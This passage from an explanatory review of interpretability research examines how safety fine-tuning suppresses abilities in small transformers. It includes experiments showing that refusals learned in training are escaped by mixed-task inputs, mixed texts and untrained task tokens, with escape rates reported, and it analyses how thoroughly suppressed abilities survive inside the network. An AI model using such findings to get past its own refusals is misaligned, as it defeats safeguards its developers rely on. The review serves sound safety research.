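The measurements so far are correlational. They describe how the weights and activations differ after safety training, and the refusals could depend on some part of the change that the researchers didn't measure. To intervene directly, they scaled the update by a factor $\alpha$:

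$$W^{\alpha} = W_{\mathrm{IT}} + \alpha\,\Delta W.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the network before safety training, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the network after it. They tried four values from 0 to 0.75, then values from 1 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1. Values above 1 move the network further than training did. In the small example, an unsafe input would give $(0, 1, 3\alpha)$ and the safe input would stay at $(1, 0, 0)$ for every $\alpha$.

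As $\alpha$ rose, the clusters moved steadily apart. The variance among unsafe inputs became more concentrated in one direction, and their activations moved further out of the old space. With supervised training, the weakest of the three methods, raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the network harder to jailbreak without further training and with little loss of accuracy on safe inputs. The researchers didn't see the same benefit with DPO or unlearning.

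Adding the update from unlearning to a network with supervised safety training made the network more resistant, and it still performed well on safe inputs. Blends of two safety-trained networks also kept high accuracy on safe inputs, whatever the proportions. The different methods seem to have produced related solutions, some stronger than others.

How much this experiment proves depends on how much of the network was scaled. "Fine-Tuning as a Wrapper over Pretrained Abilities" defines $\Delta W$ for one matrix but describes the experiment as moving between the weights before and after safety training, which suggests that the changes to every weight were scaled. If so, the results at the two endpoints add no information, because safety training changed only the weights and the full set of changes must therefore cause the refusals. The experiment does show that the effect is graded and fairly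 selective, and that it continues in the same direction past the point where training stopped. These results weren't guaranteed, since applying half of a weight change to a transformer can easily produce a network that does neither the old job nor the new one.

Scaling the full update doesn't isolate the effect of its geometry, because it scales every part of the update together, whether that part writes inside or outside the old column space and whether or not it responds to unsafe inputs. The researchers could have split each $\Delta W$ into the parts inside and outside the old column space and applied them separately. If the outside part alone made the network refuse and the inside part alone did nothing, the geometric account would have direct causal support. The experiment supports the claim that the update acts mainly on unsafe inputs, but the explanation of how it does so rests on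 correlations.

### Sensitivity to small changes in the input

Safety training also changed how strongly the output reacts when the input shifts slightly. Jain and colleagues measured this by the local Lipschitz constant, here the length of the gradient of the network's top output score with respect to its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(x) = \lVert \nabla_x \hat f(x) \rVert_2.$$

If it equals 2 at some input, then shifting the token vectors by 0.01 changes the top score by at most about 0.02.

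Sensitivity fell for unsafe inputs, most of all after DPO and unlearning, and rose for safe inputs. When every answer to an unsafe input is the null token, small differences between those inputs no longer affect the output, so the score should change little. Scaling the update had the same two effects, which grew with $\alpha$.

Jain and colleagues infer that attacks are harder to construct against networks with a larger drop in sensitivity, and their attack results mostly agree. But a gradient describes how a network responds only to very small changes around one input, and an attacker can rewrite the whole request.

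The rise in sensitivity to safe inputs seems odd at first, because the update barely responds to them. It may be that some safe inputs now have an unsafe neighbour. Before safety training, replacing a safe-dominant text with an unsafe-dominant one changed which tokens the network had to map. Afterwards, it could also change the whole answer to nulls, so the network has to react more sharply to the difference between the two texts. Accuracy on safe inputs hardly fell, but the network's greater sensitivity to them means it is not quite the old network with a filter for unsafe inputs added.

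### Whether the old mapping survives a refusal

The small example makes the wrapper seem almost inevitable, because the unsafe input keeps its first two coordinates and deleting the third restores the old output. Similarly, if the update to the real matrix writes only outside the old column space, a simple projection recovers exactly what the old weights would have produced from the same incoming vector.

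The old result can be lost at the next step, where the MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. The new directions don't line up with single neurons as they do in the example, but run across many neurons that also carry the old signal. If a neuron used to receive −2 and the update adds 3, it now receives 1. These networks use GELU, which turns −2 into about −0.05 and 1 into about 0.84. A neuron that was nearly silent is now active, so the layers after it receive a different mixture, from which the old result may or may not be readable. Earlier blocks have also changed, so the incoming vector isn't the one the old network would have received.

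Jain and colleagues don't test whether the network still computes the mapping on inputs it refuses. They didn't train a probe to read the mapped token from the activations on a refused input, or retrain the network on unsafe mappings to see how fast it recovered. Their results are compatible with a network that computes the mapping but outputs a refusal instead, and with one that detects an unsafe input early on and never finishes the computation. The network certainly keeps the mappings in general, since it uses the same task tokens on safe inputs with over 98% accuracy, but it may not apply them to the inputs it refuses.

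One could easily test which of these is true by removing only the dominant new direction from the activations on unsafe inputs and examining the output. If the network then produces the correctly mapped string, and removing a random direction of the same size doesn't have this effect, the network had computed the mapping even though it refused. If it produces nonsense, either the refusal uses more than one direction or the network never finished computing the mapping, and the next step would be to probe the earlier blocks.

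## Why suppression depends on the form of the input

The effects of fine-tuning on particular inputs may not extend to other inputs for the same task. A network that stops counting a's in response to one form of the instruction may still count them in response to another.

### Three tokens for one task

In most of the counting experiments, a single token told the network to count. Jain and colleagues also pretrained networks with three counting tokens, here called P, Q and R. P came with any of the letters a, b and c, while Q and R always came with a. They then fine-tuned the networks to count b's, always using P, and tested whether they could still count a's with each token. With a high sampling prior for b, the results were these:

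| Token | Letters in pretraining | Letter in fine-tuning | Counting a's afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | a, b, c | b | poor |
| Q or R | a | not used | perfect |

The model fails on one form of the input and scores perfectly on another that differs by only one token, so fine-tuning can't have removed every means of counting a's from the weights. This evidence is cleaner than the pruning results, which depended on a search for neurons to delete.

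The networks counted perfectly with Q and R only if the prior was high enough. Under the low prior, 999 of every 1,000 instructions with P are for counting a's, so P means almost the same as Q and R. Processing the three differently would improve the network's accuracy very little, and a change learned with P will probably affect the others too. Under the high prior, half of the instructions with P are for counting b's or c's. The network must therefore check which letter follows P, but it could ignore the letter after Q because it is always a. Jain and colleagues explain this more briefly, saying that the high prior breaks the symmetry between the tokens. Bruijns and colleagues saw something similar in their letter-copying networks, where a refusal trained on one task spread to the other when both tasks relied on the same parts.

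The high prior also allows a less interesting explanation. The network may have learned one counter for P and another for Q and R, and fine-tuning may have destroyed only the first. We could then learn nothing about the counter for P from perfect counting with Q.

Jain and colleagues partly answered this question with linear probes. As expected, a probe could read the number of a's when the instruction used Q or R. It could also read the number around the middle layers when the instruction used P, although the network no longer gave that number as its answer. A wrapper that acted only after P would produce this result.

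As in the earlier probing experiments, though, the count may be a by-product of reading the text. To check, researchers could ask the original pretrained network to count b's and probe it for the number of a's. If the probe did just as well, finding the number of a's in the fine-tuned network would be only weak evidence that it still followed the instruction.

### Inputs that escape a learned refusal

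Inputs to the safety model combine two task tokens with a text. Jain and colleagues tested the model on three kinds of input that safety training had left out:

- Mixed tasks: one task token is safe for the text and the other is unsafe.
- Mixed text: the text grows from a symbol higher up in the grammar, so it can contain both safe-dominant and unsafe-dominant parts. The task tokens are safe with the first kind of text and unsafe with the second.
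- Unfamiliar task token: one of the two task tokens never appeared in safety training. The network had learned it earlier, and it stands for the same mapping as another token that did appear.

The first two imitate requests that combine something harmless with something harmful. The third imitates a request in a language that the safety data didn't include. With 1,000 inputs of each kind, the network gave the mapped answer instead of a refusal for this share of output tokens:

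| Method | Learning rate | Ordinary unsafe | Mixed tasks | Mixed text | Unfamiliar token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | higher | 51.6% | 88.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised | lower | 72.8% | 92.5% | 100% | 100% |
| DPO | higher | 11.8% | 31.5% | 97.2% | 96.1% |
| DPO | lower | 40.7% | 56.1% | 93.5% | 93.6% |
| Unlearning | higher | 5.0% | 27.1% | 98.3% | 98.5% |
| Unlearning | lower | 31.2% | 51.2% | 95.2% | 92.3% |

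The column for ordinary unsafe inputs doesn't fit with the near-perfect refusal scores, so the baseline is uncertain. But the gap between 11.8% and 97.2% is too large for this uncertainty to matter much.

Stronger training made the refusal more reliable but did not extend it to more forms of input. With unlearning, the higher learning rate cut the score on ordinary unsafe inputs from 31.2% to 5.0% and nearly halved it on mixed tasks, but the score rose slightly on mixed text and unfamiliar tokens. DPO shows the same pattern.

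An input with mixed tasks still contains a familiar task token that is unsafe for its text, and after DPO or unlearning this is often enough for a refusal. With mixed text, neither task token determines whether the input is safe, and the text gives conflicting evidence. The network almost always answers these inputs, although one might expect it to refuse about half the time. It learned to answer every input before safety training began, so it probably needs a clear trigger to refuse.

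Safety training never defined a correct response for mixed tasks or mixed text, so the network can't have forgotten one. Whether it should refuse a half-safe text is up to the designers. The unfamiliar token is the clearest case, because the network had learned to refuse the same mapping when a different token specified it.

### Explanation or restatement

Jain and colleagues then looked inside the network for the reason, keeping only the inputs that had gotten an answer. In the later blocks, these inputs had activations close to those of safe inputs, and k-means separated the two groups poorly. The weight update ΔW, which responds strongly to ordinary unsafe inputs, barely responded to them. Jain and colleagues conclude that the network processes such inputs as if they were safe.

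This is partly circular. Inputs that got an answer resembled other inputs that got an answer, so the choice of inputs guaranteed some resemblance.

Even so, the finding rules out the plausible alternative that the refusal signal was as strong as usual but was outweighed by a competing signal to carry out the harmless part of the request. In that case, ΔW would have responded normally to the escaping inputs, and it didn't.

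Among the inputs that the network answered, those with mixed text or an unfamiliar token lay closer to the safe inputs than those with mixed tasks did. If the resemblance came only from the answer, all three kinds should have been about equally close, unless many of the mixed-task answers were only partly right. Jain and colleagues also attached one to ten extra vectors to unsafe inputs and optimised the vectors to get the mapped answer. As they added more vectors, the activations moved gradually towards those of safe inputs.

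Making ΔW 1.5 times as strong reduced escapes after supervised training, so ΔW must have responded to the escaping inputs somewhere in the network, but too weakly to cause a refusal. If those inputs had no component along the directions that ΔW responds to, scaling it would have changed nothing. Scaling didn't reduce escapes after DPO or unlearning, so those escapes may have a different cause.

To test directly whether a missing signal lets an input escape refusal, researchers could add what ΔW normally contributes for an unsafe input to the escaping input's activations and see whether the network refuses. As a control, they would need to add a random vector of the same length instead. If only the real signal restored the refusal, its absence would be the cause of the escape. It would also help to measure ΔW's response to every input, including those the network refused, and check whether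 it predicts which ones escape. Neither test would explain why the signal is weak for an unfamiliar token, but the reason may be that nothing in the training data linked that token to a refusal.

### Two ways to solve a regression problem

Both experiments suggest that fine-tuning adds something that blocks or alters an old ability. In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed instead that a network may keep its old ability but change which task it infers from the input. They studied this in transformers trained on regression problems given in the prompt. They also studied language models, and Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite their work for the finding that a different prompt can bring back capabilities that a language model seemed to have lost.

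In the simplest regression problem of this kind, the prompt contains pairs of numbers that roughly follow a straight line through zero:

$$y_i = w\,x_i + \text{noise}.$$

The slope $w$ differs from prompt to prompt, so the network has to infer it from the examples and predict $y$ for a new $x$ without any change to its weights.

The best method depends on where the slopes come from. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) compares two possibilities, using inputs of eight numbers instead of one. In the first, every slope comes from a fixed list. The network can memorise the list, work out how well each slope $w_j$ fits the examples, and average the slopes accordingly:

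$$\hat w_{\text{list}} = \sum_j p_j w_j, \qquad p_j \propto \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_i (y_i - w_j x_i)^2\Big),$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. In the second, the slopes follow a bell curve around zero, here with a variance of 1. The best method is then ridge regression, which fits a slope to the examples and pulls it slightly towards zero:

$$\hat w_{\text{gen}} = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sum_i x_i^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

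This general method also works for slopes that the network has never seen.

Now suppose that a share $\pi$ of the pretraining prompts use a slope from the list and the rest use a slope from the bell curve. Networks learn to make the average squared error small, and the prediction that minimises it is the expected value of $y$ given everything in the prompt. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) gives the derivation. The expected value splits into two parts, one for each possible source of the slope:

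$$\hat y = \rho\,\hat w_{\text{list}}\,x + (1-\rho)\,\hat w_{\text{gen}}\,x.$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability, given the prompt $S$, that the slope came from the list. Bayes' rule gives it in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{P(S\mid\text{list})}{P(S\mid\text{general})}.$$

The first factor is the network's prior, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. An ideal network therefore contains both methods and blends their predictions.

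Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, derive a similar formula for any number of task groups, in which the weight on a group also depends on how typical the inputs $x$ are for it. The form of an input can therefore shift the weights even before the network receives any answers.

### How fine-tuning shifts the weights

An invented example shows the effect. The list contains two slopes, 1 and −1, and the noise has variance 1. The prompt has four examples, all with $x = 1$, and their answers average 2. The network must predict $y$ for a fifth input, also $x = 1$.

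The list method predicts 1.0, because the slope of 1 fits far better than −1. The general method predicts $8/(4+1) = 1.6$. An average of 2 has a probability density of about 0.054 if the slope came from the list and 0.072 if it came from the bell curve, so the evidence favours the general method by about four to three.

If 20% of the pretraining prompts used the list, the prior odds are one to four. Multiplying these odds by 0.054/0.072, or 0.75, gives 0.19, so the list method gets a weight of 16% and the blended prediction is about 1.5.

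Fine-tuning then uses only prompts from the list, and the network comes to behave as if 99% of prompts were of that kind. The odds are now 99 times 0.75, or about 74 to 1, in favor of the list method, and the prediction drops to 1.01. The general method still predicts 1.6 in the formula, but its weight is only 1.3%, so the network appears from its answers to have lost it.

The formula also suggests that we could bring back the general method without training by doubling all the answers in the prompt and then halving the network's prediction. The general method's final result stays the same, because doubling the answers doubles its prediction. But the listed slopes are still 1 and −1, and both are very unlikely to produce answers that average 4. The evidence then favours the general method by almost 100,000 to 1, which outweighs the prior odds of 99 to 1 against it.

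| Situation | Prior share of the list | Weight on the list method | Final prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 20% | 16% | 1.51 |
| After fine-tuning | 99% | 98.7% | 1.01 |
| After fine-tuning, with rescaled answers | 99% | 0.1% | 1.60 |

Adding ordinary examples also lowers the weight on the list method, though more slowly. With 16 examples instead of four and the same average, the weight falls from 98.7% to 31%.

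This account suits light fine-tuning best. If fine-tuning raised the prior share of the list to exactly 100%, the general method would have no weight and no prompt could bring it back. With long enough training on listed slopes alone, nothing would keep the share below 100%, since the general method can only add to the network's error.

### Whether transformers work this way

The formula describes an ideal predictor, which a trained transformer can only approximate. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), for example, derives the exact formula for a mixture of problems with different noise levels and points out that its weights depend on the examples in a complicated way, which a transformer using this formula would have to imitate.

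Transformers can at least keep two methods and use the one that suits the prompt. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) describes a single transformer trained on two kinds of regression, one in which all the inputs matter and one in which only a few do. On each kind, it performed about as well as a network trained only on that kind.

Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 examples of "biased" addition, whose answers followed a different rule, and saw its weighting of the two tasks shift as the prompt included more examples. After two examples, 34% of its answers were wrong by the ordinary rule and 96% by the biased one. After 16 examples, 85% were wrong by the ordinary rule and 17% by the biased one. GPT-4 evidently started from the familiar task and needed many examples to move to the unfamiliar one. Evidence would have to overcome a prior shifted by fine-tuning in much the same way.

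Fine-tuning may do more than shift a prior, however, and the result depends on which weights it can change. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) reports experiments with a simplified transformer that solves regression problems. The researchers fine-tuned the model on one task, then tested it on the exact opposite task, with examples in the prompt. The model made larger errors when fine-tuning had changed all the parameters than when it had changed only the value matrix, which determines what attention passes on from each position. Bayes' rule can describe how far the balance between tasks has shifted, but not which parts of the network caused the shift.

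### Telling the three accounts apart

We now have three accounts of how fine-tuning suppresses an ability: it puts a wrapper on the ability's output, sends flagged inputs down a separate path, or changes the model's guess about the task. *HyperRepair* (2026) lists task inference, the idea behind the third, among several explanations in which a fine-tuned model keeps its knowledge but has trouble accessing or applying it. Under all three accounts, some other form of input can bring the old behaviour back, so we can't choose between them from the share of inputs that escape suppression, however high it is.

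They do make different predictions about the old answer inside the network:

| Account | Old answer on a suppressed input | Effect of raising it by 1 inside the network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper such as "count plus 1" | computed, then altered | the output rises by 1 |
| Separate path | perhaps never computed | none |
| Changed guess | computed, but given little weight | the output rises by a small fraction |

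Researchers could measure this by finding the direction in the activations that carries the old answer, changing the value there and seeing how far the output moves. In the regression example, raising the general method's slope by 1 should raise the prediction by 0.013 after fine-tuning, because that method has 1.3% of the weight. With 16 examples in the prompt, the same edit should raise it by 0.69. The wrapper account does not predict that the output would become more sensitive to the edit as examples are added.

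When the model refuses, this test can't distinguish a wrapper from a separate path, because a wrapper that replaces every answer with the same null token hides any change in the old answer. Researchers would first have to remove the refusal signal.

A second measurement compares many inputs before and after fine-tuning. Taking logarithms turns the odds formula into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \log\frac{P(S\mid\text{list})}{P(S\mid\text{general})}.$$

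If fine-tuning changes only the prior, it changes only the first term and shifts the log-odds of every prompt by the same amount, about 6.0 in the example. Researchers can work out $\rho$ from the network's answers, since a prediction of 1.3, halfway between 1.0 and 1.6, means equal weights. They could then plot the log-odds against the evidence in each prompt, for the network before and after fine-tuning. The two lines would be parallel if only the prior had changed. A separate path would instead produce a large shift for inputs that resemble the flagged ones and almost none for the rest.

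Palit and colleagues measured something quite similar, but with facts instead of regression. They trained a transformer on invented biographies of two groups of people, A and B. For each question, such as a person's home town, the two groups' answers came from separate halves of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned the transformer on new people whose answers all came from B's half. It soon stopped answering correctly about group A. As fine-tuning continued, it got many of those answers right again, although the fine-tuning data included no one from group A. Its accuracy on group A then slowly declined.

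For each old fact, Palit and colleagues split the change in the network's output scores since fine-tuning began into the average change over all of group A's facts about the same attribute and a remainder specific to that fact. When they subtracted the average, the collapse disappeared and only the slow deterioration remained. When they kept only the average, the collapse was shallower and was followed by a recovery. Fine-tuning had evidently pushed all the answers towards B's half at once, while the differences between individual facts survived.

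The same shift appears across many inputs, as we would expect if fine-tuning had changed the network's guess to favor answers from B's half, whoever the question is about. This doesn't fit a path that only certain flagged inputs trigger. The shift could still come from a wrapper, though, because adding the same adjustment to the answer scores for every question is about the simplest wrapper possible.

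The data determined which kind of forgetting occurred. When the new people's answers came from both halves, the network slowly got worse at the facts about both groups, with no sudden collapse. The common shift appears only if the new answers share something that the old ones lack. Refusal is an extreme case because every unsafe input gets the same answer.

The idea of a changed prior fits the safety model less well. A changed prior should make refusal more likely for every input, but ΔW has little effect on safe inputs. The model might still answer safe inputs if the evidence for answering them was overwhelming, but their activations should show the shift toward refusal.

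The changed-guess account could still hold if safety training also changed how strongly each input counts as evidence for a refusal. But a network that has learned to treat only certain inputs as evidence for refusing has in effect learned a separate path for flagged inputs, so the two accounts would describe the same mechanism.

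## When fine-tuning does more than add a wrapper

A wrapper, a separate path and a changed guess would all leave the old ability somewhere in the network, but heavier fine-tuning can destroy that ability. This is clearest in the compiled networks, because researchers can look for the part of the program that fails.

### Learning rates that break the program

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned their compiled networks for 10,000 steps at each of four learning rates. Compiled networks have no pretraining rate for comparison, so they called the rates large or small relative to what is usual for their optimiser. The table gives accuracy on ordinary strings, which lack the planted correlation. The counter had to switch from counting a's to counting b's, and the max identifier had to switch from identifying the fifth-largest letter to identifying the letter at another rank.

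| Learning rate | Correlated share of fine-tuning strings | Counter, a's | Counter, b's | Max identifier, old rank | Max identifier, new rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 35.8% | 0.7% | 16.8% | 37.8% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0.0% | 98.8% | 16.3% | 52.6% |
| 0.01 | 100% | 4.2% | 0.2% | 23.8% | 14.4% |
| 0.001 | 0% | 25.7% | 27.2% | 4.5% | 28.5% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 10.3% | 2.2% | 12.8% | 14.0% |
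| 0.0001 | 0% | 10.6% | 28.7% | 0.5% | 91.1% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10.6% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

Without the correlation, the networks fine-tuned at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 behave almost identically. Both count b's nearly perfectly and never give the number of a's. But retraining each on the old task at a hundredth of its fine-tuning rate turned the attention back to the a's only in the network fine-tuned at 0.01. The other network failed to recover even though its retraining rate was ten times higher.

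A high rate doesn't cause this damage by itself. When all the fine-tuning strings had the correlation, the counter could fit them without learning to count b's, so it kept attending to the a's even at a rate of 0.1. It gave the number of a's on 35.8% of ordinary strings, more than any other counter in the table.

The max identifier's results are stranger. Without the correlation, its accuracy on the new rank is 91.1% at a learning rate of 0.0001, 28.5% at 0.001, 52.6% at 0.01 and 99.3% at 0.1. At 0.0001, as the attention maps showed, the sorting step survived and only the reading step changed. At the three higher rates, the sorting step broke down. Jain and colleagues say this breakdown is why the network did badly on the new task, which is right for 0.001 and 0.01 but can't be right for 0.1, where the network did best.

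A likely explanation is that there are two ways to learn the new rank. A network can keep the sorted order and read off a different place in it, or it can throw the program away and learn the task afresh. The lowest rate allows only the small change, and the highest allows a full rebuild. The rates in between were high enough to break the sorter and too low to replace it within 10,000 steps. The attention maps support this, because at 0.1 the third block's attention no longer lands on the right letter, and yet the network gives the right letter almost every time. It must be getting the answer some other way. (The researchers checked the maps on only three example inputs, so this is thinner evidence than the accuracies.)

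The rebuilt solution was also less general than the one that reused the sorter. On strings with the correlation, where the letters at the two ranks are a fixed distance apart in the alphabet, the network fine-tuned at 0.1 on uncorrelated data found the new letter only 34.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for the one fine-tuned at 0.0001. These strings are valid instances of the task, and a program that sorts the letters handles them correctly.

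So there is no single learning rate at which wrapping stops. A rate of 0.001 wrecked the sorter, while the counter could still recover after 0.01. The task matters in the grammar-trained networks too. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned networks with a medium sampling prior and the longest pretraining at the average pretraining rate, without any correlation. These were the results on the old letter, a:

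| Old task | Before fine-tuning | After 1,000 steps | After 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the a's | 100% | 99.9% | 92.6% |
| Find the sixth a | 99.2% | 96.2% | 0.0% |

With the same prior, rate and number of steps, one ability stayed in use while the other disappeared from the output. Because this result covers only outputs, a wrapper could still be suppressing an intact ability. The drop to zero occurred between steps 1,000 and 10,000, so a study that ended at step 1,000 would have found almost no effect.

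### Two tasks learned together or in turn

The damage described so far came from fine-tuning, but how pretraining arranged the abilities also matters. The best evidence for this comes from the letter-copying networks of Bruijns and colleagues. Each prompt contained four worked examples and a fifth string to complete. If the examples are kqzbn:k, fhdsi:f, owrxc:o and vutpl:v, the network should complete jaegm with its first letter, j. If the letters after the colons had been n, i, c and l, it should answer with the last letter, m.

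All the networks trained on the shifting mix, which began at 90 to 10, learned to do this on new strings, but 78 of the 100 trained on the even mix did not. Those 78 memorised the training set. Their training loss kept falling, but they got about half the new strings right, as they would by picking the first or the last letter at random. Learning one task before the other helped. The benefit doesn't seem to come from the particular task that came first or from the gradual change in the mix, since starting with the other task worked in all 30 runs and a constant mix of 85 to 15 worked in all five. The even mix still failed when every round used fresh training strings, with none of 20 networks succeeding, compared with 19 of 20 on the shifting mix.

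To teach refusal, the researchers fine-tuned the successful networks at a thirtieth of the pretraining learning rate. The right answer to 90% of the prompts was a refusal token, and the other 10% were ordinary examples of the task the network was meant to keep. The shifting-mix networks stayed accurate on that task. In the even-mix networks, refusal spread to both tasks, and accuracy on the task to be kept dropped before recovering. The result was the same whichever task the researchers taught the networks to refuse.

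The researchers blanked out the second layer's attention to find which parts of the network each task depended on. This cut the even-mix networks' accuracy to 51.9% on copying the first letter and 42.9% on copying the last, but in the other networks it ruined only the first-letter task.

Ablation can show that a part is necessary without showing what information passes through it, so they also used activation patching. They took a prompt and made a copy with the worked examples relabeled to fit the other task. They ran the network on the copy, restored one set of activations from the original run, and measured how much of the original accuracy returned. The keys and values in this table belong to the second layer's attention. Keys help determine which positions the attention draws from, and values are the information it passes on from those positions.

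| Restored activations | Shifting mix, first letter | Shifting mix, last letter | Even mix, first letter | Even mix, last letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys | 81.2% | 39.0% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Values | 19.7% | 19.3% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Keys and values | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Input to the second MLP | 54.9% | 89.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the even-mix networks, both tasks go only through the keys. The shifting-mix networks send the first-letter task mainly through the keys and the last-letter task mainly through the MLP, but the overlap is large. The individual networks also varied a lot, with standard deviations of 20 to 37 percentage points for most of the partial recoveries. The attention can even solve the last-letter task on its own if it gets the right keys and values, although the ablation shows that these networks can do without it.

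### Where the refusal runs

After the refusal training, Bruijns and colleagues repeated the patching, this time copying activations from a prompt that the network refused into the matching prompt for the other task. In the even-mix networks, patching the keys alone triggered a refusal, and patching the MLP had no effect. In the shifting-mix networks, the keys, values and MLP all contributed. They conclude that the refusal runs through the parts that did the original task, and that fine-tuning changed more than the final readout.

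This doesn't fit well with the idea of a wrapper as a separate, removable piece. In the counting networks, removing a few neurons removed the wrapper and brought back the old count. But if the same attention both selects the letter and triggers the refusal, removing it would stop the copying as well as the refusal. Shared attention also fits the spread of refusal in the even-mix networks, where both tasks depended on that attention.

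The patching result is still consistent with a wrapper. Suppose fine-tuning had left the attention unchanged and altered only the readout, so that the network refused whenever the attention picked the last letter's position. Patching the keys would still cause a refusal, because it changes the readout's input. Any wrapper depends on the parts that compute the result it wraps. Of the parts measured, the second layer added the most to the refusal token's score, but that measurement also depends on the readout weights.

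Restoring the original attention weights in the refusing network, while keeping every other change, would settle whether fine-tuning wrapped the old mechanism or rewrote it. If the network still refused, the refusal would happen downstream of the old mechanism, as the wrapper picture predicts. If it went back to copying letters, fine-tuning would have rewritten the mechanism itself. A probe for the letter that the network would have copied would also help, since a network can refuse through its old parts and still compute the old answer at an intermediate step.

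One further measurement suggests that refusal training can do more than add a step. In the even-mix networks, the activations for the two tasks at the end of the second layer pointed in nearly the same direction before refusal training and gradually moved apart during it. In the shifting-mix networks, they were almost at right angles from the start and changed little. To refuse only one task, the even-mix networks had to separate activations that pretraining had merged. Across a range of training settings, networks whose parts were less specialised also tended to refuse too much, and this held even for the rare even-mix networks that had developed separate parts.

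### Rules learned early

The second experiment by Bruijns and colleagues used invented profiles of people, with features such as name, job, city and pet. Five rules restricted which features could occur together. For example, anyone called Alice had to be a builder, and anyone who played tennis had to live in Sydney unless a higher-priority rule applied.

The researchers pretrained four-layer networks, 20 for each schedule, on a mix of sentences that obeyed the rules and sentences that broke them. In one schedule, the share of sentences that broke a rule stayed at 40%. In another, it rose from 5% to 80%, but the total number of rule-breaking sentences was the same. The researchers then fine-tuned all the networks on sentences that broke no rule.

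Both groups of networks almost stopped breaking the rules when they generated text freely. But when they were given the beginning of a sentence that triggered a rule and had to fill in the restricted feature, such as Alice's job, the networks from the constant schedule still put more probability on forbidden answers than the other group did. A developer who read only samples of free text would have judged the two groups equally well trained.

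The control schedules make this more surprising, because in this case the earliest material mattered most, when one would expect the most recent to. Networks whose share of rule-breaking sentences rose from 5% to 80% ended up about as reliable as networks that saw 5% throughout. Networks whose share fell from 80% to 5% did as badly as networks that saw 80% throughout.

The rule-following depended on the first layer, where attention connects the end of the sentence to the word that triggers the rule. Cutting that connection made all the networks break more rules, especially in the rising-schedule group. This is nearly the opposite of what Jain and colleagues found, since their wrappers were usually in the later half of the network. It looks more like amplification of an ability the network already had. The rising schedule plausibly built a rule-following mechanism early, which later sentences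 masked without removing, and a little clean data was enough to restore its effect. If so, wanted abilities can survive further training in the same way that unwanted ones survive safety training.

### Building a skill from two old ones

Fine-tuning does more than add a wrapper when it breaks or rearranges an old ability. It would also do more if it produced an ability the network didn't have. Most of the controlled work on this uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Because such training can only reward what the model already produces at least occasionally, some researchers think it only amplifies existing abilities. Others think it can combine two known skills into a third.

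The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, its chance of success within $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

An answer that appears once in a thousand attempts has a 40% chance of appearing at least once in 512 attempts. If training had only made such answers more common, the original model should catch up with the trained one as the number of attempts, $k$, grows.

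Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, ran this test on invented biographies. They divided 39 kinds of relation, such as spouse or business partner, into two sets. The model had to remember facts of one kind from training and read facts of the other kind in the prompt. A combined question needs both. To find the occupation of the business partner of a newspaper's new chief editor, for instance, the model might read who the editor is and remember the rest. They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with supervised examples, either of the two separate skills or of the combined task. This was its accuracy on combined questions:

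| Supervised training | Familiar chains of relations | New chains of familiar relations | Chains with an untrained relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined task | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The model that had practised the combined task did far better on familiar chains but fell behind on relations that its practice questions had never used. (A table in the paper's appendix gives 7.8% instead of 18.4%, which would make the drop steeper.) Both models were then trained by reinforcement learning on combined questions and rewarded only for the right final answer. The model with separate skills improved enormously, while the other hardly improved. Both skills were necessary, since models that had learned only one generalised poorly after the same training. Models that had started from equal scores after a little practice on the combined task also generalised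 poorly.

On pass@k, the model that started from the combined task did no better after reinforcement learning than before it once both versions had about 32 attempts. The model that started from separate skills still did much better after reinforcement learning, even at 512 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates a new skill when the model already has the component skills, and otherwise only amplifies existing ones.

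The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. If a model gets each step of a five-step question right one time in five, it will answer correctly about once in 3,000 attempts, and 512 attempts will include a correct answer only 15% of the time. If training raises its accuracy on each step to four in five, a single attempt succeeds about a third of the time, and 512 attempts almost always include a correct answer. Training would then produce a huge gap at 512 attempts without teaching the model any new step or new way of joining steps. Something similar may have happened here. Among the questions that stayed wrong, 86% of the first errors before reinforcement learning were about facts in the prompt, and they came on average less than a fifth of the way through the chain. Afterwards this share was 30%, and the first error came near the end. The model had become much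 better at reading the prompt in the middle of a chain, which could be called either a new skill or a more reliable old one.

### Shortcuts that researchers can inspect

A more convincing case needs steps that are recognizably new. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on an artificial grammar with 20 symbols. For example, a rule might expand b to dff, so dff contracts to b. They pretrained the model on random chains of single expansions and contractions. In the later task, it had to contract a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, writing out each step. The harder problems were too long to solve within that limit one contraction at a time.

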